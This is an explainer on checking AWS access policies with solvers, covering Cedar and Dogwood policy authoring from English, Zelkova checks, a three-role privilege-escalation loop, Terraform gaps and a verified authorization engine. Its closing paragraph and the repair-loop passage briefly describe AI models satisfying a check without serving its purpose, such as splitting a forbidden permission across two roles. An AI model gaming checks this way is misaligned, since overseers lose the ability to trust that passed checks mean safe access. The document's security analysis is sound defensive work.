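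An administrator can write the policy in Cedar or describe it in English. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a language model translates the English description into Cedar. AgentCore generates a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools and checks the policy against it. A solver-based tool called Cedar Analysis then looks for logical errors, and the model uses the results to correct its translation. When the administrator attaches policies to the gateway, Cedar Analysis also checks how they work together.

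| Check | Example of a policy that fails |
|---|---|
| every tool and parameter exists | it names a tool that the agent doesn't have |
| the policy can allow something | the customer's tier must be both Gold and Platinum |
| the policy doesn't allow everything | the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100 |
| policies don't cancel each other out | one permits Gold refunds under $100, another forbids Gold refunds under $500 |

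These checks need no specification, because hardly anyone wants a policy that fails them. For the same reason, they can't detect a sensible policy that differs from what the administrator asked for. If the administrator asks for refunds of up to $500 and the model writes $5,000, the policy passes all four checks. AWS reports that the feedback makes the translations significantly more accurate but gives no figures. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar system, which also checks for syntax errors, schema errors and contradictions. AUTOCEDAR adds limits drawn from the owner's document, but someone has to review them.

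Cedar Analysis can also compare an updated policy with the old one. In AWS's example, a store offers bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition to the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks like it makes the policy stricter. The analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive, and the store's owner can decide whether they intended that.

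AgentCore has since added rules that depend on what an agent did earlier, such as a limit on transfers within 12 hours. These rules are written in Dogwood, another AWS policy language, which builds on Cedar. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how ambiguous ordinary English can be. "No more than three transfers per hour" could apply to each caller or to each account. A cap on the total "transferred" may or may not include failed attempts. The authoring tool included them because that was the safer reading. Units can also cause mistakes. If a rule limits refunds to $2,500 but the refund tool counts in cents, a policy with the number 2500 limits them to $25.

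Dogwood's validation tools check that a policy is well formed and uses names that exist. AWS states that this "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant" and leaves that judgement to the document's owner. AgentCore helps by showing each policy next to the sentence it came from. It also sets aside sentences that can't become policies, such as an instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest. Before enforcing a policy, administrators can run it in a mode that only logs its decisions, as AWS's *Temporal policies* describes.

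The solver can't check these rules. According to InfoQ (2026), Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support conditions about earlier events, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. So for some of the rules that are hardest to state precisely, owners have to rely on reading the policy and checking logs.

### Meaning it and being entitled to it

Most of these systems ask a "user" or "reviewer" what the policy should allow, without checking whether that person has the authority to decide. In a company, the person requesting access often can't grant it. Even if a developer perfectly describes a request to read the production database, and a solver proves that the new policy allows exactly that, someone with authority still has to decide whether the access is acceptable.

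*Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) separates interpreting a request from deciding whether to grant it. It deals with requests like those employees send to a help desk, such as one to control "the robot arm". A language model uses the organisation's records to identify the user and service the request refers to, and puts the request into a structured form. The model can't see or change the current policy. A separate step decides whether to grant the request, so a misreading by the model doesn't change anyone's access by itself.

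At the hospital, too, a receptionist can explain which test results she needs to see, and a model can turn her explanation into a policy, but someone responsible for the patients' records still has to approve it.

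## What does a passed check leave unproved?

Suppose a new policy for the invoice bucket passes `CheckNoPublicAccess`. The solver has then proved that the policy, as Zelkova translates it, doesn't give the public access to the bucket. The company wants to know whether anyone who shouldn't see the invoices can get at them, and that also depends on other policies, values that don't exist yet, the program that enforces the policies, and later changes. Better engineering can close most of these gaps, and AWS has already closed some, but it can't help when the check tests too narrow a property.

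### Three policies that pass alone

On AWS, one role can take on another through an action called `sts:AssumeRole` and then act with the other role's permissions. *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning* shows how this can go wrong with three roles. Here they are with invented jobs:

```
R1  (runs builds)            allow sts:AssumeRole on R2
R2  (deploys programs)       allow sts:AssumeRole on R3
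R3  (manages permissions)    allow iam:AttachRolePolicy on R1
```

The security team wants to make sure no role can extend its own permissions. It runs `CheckAccessNotGranted` on each policy, with `iam:AttachRolePolicy` as the forbidden action and the role itself as the resource. All three policies pass, because R1 and R2 can't attach policies to anything and R3 can attach them only to R1.

But a program running as R1 can take on R2, use R2 to take on R3, and then, as R3, attach a policy with full administrator rights to R1. Each permission may make sense for the job it belongs to, and removing any one of the three would break the loop. (Each role also has a policy that controls who may take it on. If those policies name only the roles that need them, they pass the public-access check too.)

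Amazon's tool for finding such loops, Security Invariants, builds a graph of all the resources in a set of accounts. If Zelkova finds that R1 can take on R2, the tool adds a link between them. A second program, Apache Jena, searches the finished graph for patterns that security engineers have described as dangerous. Tiros similarly combines individual remote logins into a longer route.

AWS runs the tool on its own services before launch, and it can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. In a sample of 12 reviews, one took five minutes and another 12 hours, so the tool suits regular scans better than a check on every pull request. The teams that received the findings dismissed 7% of them, nearly always because the resource was only for testing or something else already dealt with the risk. 0.1% of findings were wrong. These figures measure false alarms, not missed risks, and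 the tool can find only the patterns that someone has written a rule for.

### One request, several policies

Even a single request can depend on more than one policy. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a role called Ace, in account 111, that asks to read a file from a bucket called Photo in account 222:

| Policy on the bucket | Policy on Ace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| allows account 111 | none | denied |
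| none | allows reading Photo | denied |
| allows account 111 | allows reading Photo | allowed |

In the last row, Ace has access even though the bucket's policy names the account and not Ace, because AWS lets the account's administrator pass the account's access on to Ace. Running Zelkova on each policy separately and requiring both to allow the request would miss this access, since Zelkova finds that the bucket's policy doesn't allow a request from Ace. Missing access that exists is more dangerous than reporting access that doesn't.

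A correct formula has to test the bucket's policy twice, with a different principal each time:

```
allowed  =  Ace's policy allows Ace
            AND (the bucket's policy allows Ace
                 OR the bucket's policy allows account 111)
            AND nothing explicitly denies the request
```

Barnett and colleagues built IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, which writes such formulas for any combination of AWS policy types, including organisation-wide limits. It uses Zelkova for each individual policy. The tool runs as an internal AWS service and handles about two million requests a week, 99% of them within 349 milliseconds. Amazon uses it, for example, to list everyone who could reach stored payment and health records.

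This wouldn't be enough to find the loop through R1, R2 and R3, because the formula describes one request under a fixed set of policies. The loop takes several requests, and the last one changes a policy.

AWS customers can get a similar analysis through Access Analyzer's internal access findings. The customer selects important resources, and the service lists the users and roles inside the account or organisation that can reach them. According to AWS, the analysis accounts for the policies on the resource, the policies on the user or role, and the limits set by the organisation or an administrator.

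The service covers two kinds of S3 bucket, two kinds of database snapshot, and the tables and streams of the database service DynamoDB, but not queues, encryption keys or roles. It produces no findings for an organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles. AWS says it analyses the policies that apply to each user or role, but doesn't mention other roles that the user or role could take on. So R1 would probably appear on the list for the invoice bucket only after making itself an administrator.

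### A policy that isn't in the plan

A check before deployment may not see the policy at all. In this Terraform file, a developer creates a bucket together with a policy that lets a program read it:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "invoices" {
  bucket = "invoices"
}

resource "aws_iam_policy" "reader" {
  name   = "invoice-reader"
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version   = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
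      Effect   = "Allow"
      Action   = "s3:GetObject"
      Resource = "${aws_s3_bucket.invoices.arn}/*"
    }]
  })
}
```

A person can read almost the whole policy here. Only the bucket's ARN is missing, because Terraform gets it from AWS after creating the bucket. But Terraform stores the policy as a single string, and an answer on HashiCorp's forum, in *Count depending on resources when it is clearly not null*, explains that Terraform can't represent a partly known string. One missing value therefore makes the whole policy unknown, and the plan shows only "known after apply".

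bullpup597, in *New S3 bucket and policy*, another discussion on that forum, reports that later changes do appear in the plan once the bucket exists. The policy most likely to escape the check is therefore the first version, which also has no older version to compare with.

What happens next depends on the tool. According to the guide to an older fork of Terraform's policy validator, *IAM Policy Validator for Terraform*, the tool reports "no IAM policy found" in such a case, and it exits with code zero, the usual signal for success, when it has no findings. A pipeline that looks only at the exit code would then approve an unchecked policy. Newer versions may behave differently, but a team can easily test this with a file like the one above.

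AWS made the opposite choice in Guard, a tool that tests templates against a customer's own rules. If a rule applies to a certain type of resource and the template contains none, the rule fails unless its author has added a condition for that case. This can be a nuisance, but it prevents a rule from passing when it has checked nothing.

There are several ways to deal with unknown values:

- The developer can write out the ARN, as in the invoice policy, because the company chose the bucket's name itself. This doesn't work for identifiers that AWS generates, such as those of networks and encryption keys.
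- The pipeline can stop whenever the plan contains a policy it can't read.
- The team can create everything in a test account and check the finished policies there.

For CloudFormation templates, *cfn-policy-validator* evaluates functions and fills in built-in parameters, such as the account number, then extracts the policies and sends them to Access Analyzer.

*Pre-deployment Security Assessment for Cloud Services Through Semantic Reasoning* (Cauli, Li and colleagues, 2021) translates CloudFormation templates into description logic, a family of logics for describing things and the relations between them. In this translation, anything the template leaves out is unknown rather than false.

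Suppose a template sends notices about an encrypted bucket to a queue that another team created earlier. The template doesn't contain the queue's settings, so a scanner that searches it for unencrypted queues finds none. Cauli and colleagues instead test whether an encrypted bucket could be sending notices to an unencrypted queue. The template doesn't rule this out, so the check fails. Missing information also counts against the template when they check for protections. For example, a check that all buckets keep logs passes only if the template guarantees that they do.

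In an evaluation that ran 50 checks on each of 15 public templates, 142 of the 750 checks failed. Of those, 32 failed because the template used outside resources with unknown settings. No analysis of the template alone could settle those 32. Someone would have to look up the real resources, or the tool would have to combine the template with a snapshot of the account, as it would for a planned network.

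### Does the engine agree with the solver?

A proof about Zelkova's formula applies to AWS only if the formula agrees with the engine that accepts or refuses live requests. That engine makes about a billion decisions a second, and for years AWS checked it with tests and code reviews.

In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025), Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe how AWS replaced its authorization engine. They used Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, to specify precisely what the engine should decide. They then wrote a faster engine in the same language and proved that it always gives the same answer as the specification. The work took four years. AWS deployed the new engine in 2024, and it runs about three times as fast as the old one.

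The proof didn't show that the specification was right. Customers depended on the old engine's behaviour, including undocumented details, so AWS ran both engines on the same live requests and compared the answers. The comparison revealed seven mismatches, all caused by the specification. In one, the team had left milliseconds out of dates, reasoning that a policy change takes seconds to spread through AWS. The old engine kept the milliseconds, so some requests got different answers. Other mismatches involved wildcards and unusual characters. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests.

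A millisecond will rarely affect anyone's access. But the team found the last seven differences only in real traffic, after it had already proved 52 properties of the specification and fixed 13 differences found by earlier tests.

This proof doesn't cover Zelkova, whose formulas are a separate translation of the same policy language. AWS's confidence in those formulas comes from years of testing and use. Barnett and colleagues also tested how IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer combines policies. They generated about 1,500 cases to cover the possible combinations of policy types and outcomes, and their model gave the same result as the engine every time.

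They ran the same cases through a program based on AWS's public documentation and found two situations that the documentation didn't describe correctly. AWS has since updated it. Until then, a person or language model could have learned the published rules perfectly and still written a policy that didn't behave as expected.

Cedar's developers prove properties of a formal model of the engine, then run millions of automatic tests to check that the production program agrees with the model, according to *Cedar*, a summary of the language's design. Chakarov and colleagues argue that their method gives more assurance about the running program, although it relies on a translation from Dafny to Java that they tested and reviewed but did not prove correct.

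The gap between Zelkova and the engine is probably the least worrying for customers. Millions of checks a day would tend to expose common errors, and AWS now has an exact specification that someone could use to try to prove Zelkova's translation correct.

### When the solver has no answer

AWS's custom policy checks return FAIL when Zelkova can't reach an answer. That is the safe choice for a check on excessive access, but it can still cause harm. If a developer submits a new policy to close a public bucket and the solver can't handle another part of that policy, a pipeline that blocks every FAIL leaves the bucket public until someone steps in.

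When the solver returns no answer, the model in a repair loop can't distinguish this from a real violation, so it may drop a condition that the company needs just because the shorter version is easier to solve. A better loop would treat "no answer" as a separate result and send it to a person.

Access Analyzer takes the same cautious approach to external access, reporting a finding when it can't determine whether a statement lets an outsider in. For internal access, however, an organisation above the size limit gets no findings, which could look much like a passed check on a dashboard. A pipeline should therefore require evidence that a check ran and finished, not just an absence of findings.

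### Changes after the check

Suppose the invoice bucket's policy passes every check on Monday. On Thursday, during an outage, an engineer opens the bucket to a partner company by hand and forgets to undo the change. The Terraform file hasn't changed, so it still passes. Security Invariants has a check for differences between the live settings and the file.

Access Analyzer looks at live policies too, but AWS lists several exceptions to its usual delay of about 30 minutes:

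| Situation | Time until the analysis |
|---|---|
| change to an S3 access point that covers several regions | up to 6 hours |
| change to an organisation's limits on its resources | up to 24 hours |
| problem with the delivery of activity logs | up to 24 hours |
| any change that affects only internal access | next daily scan |

It can alert the team automatically, but by then the access has already existed for some time.

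A policy's effect can also change without an edit. Suppose the bucket is open to everyone in the company's AWS organisation, and the company then buys a competitor and adds its accounts. The policy is the same and the proof is still valid, but thousands of new people can read the invoices. A list of forbidden actions can also go out of date. AWS keeps adding operations, and a wildcard such as `s3:*` includes any new S3 action, even one the security team would have forbidden.

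Rules that AWS enforces all the time, such as S3 Block Public Access, protect better against later changes than a check in a pipeline, because they apply no matter who makes the change or how. An organisation can also set limits that apply to every request in its accounts. But a mistake in one of those limits can cut off many programs at once, so Amazon uses IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer to test that changes to its own limits neither open up forbidden access nor remove permissions that applications need.

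### Access that is allowed and still wrong

Most of the checks in this reference set only an upper limit on what a policy allows, so they leave out the second half of that test. Setting a lower limit requires a list of what the program needs. One AWS service that sets up resources in customers' accounts has such a list and uses IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer to find out in advance whether any of its actions would fail.

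Activity logs can help a team that has no list of what its program needs. Access Analyzer can write a policy from the actions a role has taken, and it can report permissions the role hasn't used for a set number of days. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't prove what the program needs. A job that closes the accounts once a year may appear to need no permissions, and so may a role that exists only for emergencies.

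Stronger solvers also can't prevent the misuse of access granted for good reasons. The reporting program has to read every invoice, but a thief with its credentials can send the same requests, and so can an employee who copies the files before leaving for a competitor. A policy can restrict access based on who is asking, what they request and where they connect from, but not on why they want the data or what they will do with it.

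Some data flows are visible in the configuration. In an example from Cauli and colleagues, a bucket of customer data stores its access logs in a second bucket. The second bucket sends notices to a messaging service, which emails the developers. Each setting looks reasonable, but together they send information about customers' activity out of the system by email. Their tool found this path because the template declares every link in it. It couldn't have found a program that reads an invoice and posts the contents on a website.

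The limit may also express the wrong intention, as with the album that any producer could download. People and AI models whose work has to pass a check may learn to satisfy the check without serving its purpose, for example by splitting a forbidden permission between two roles that each pass.
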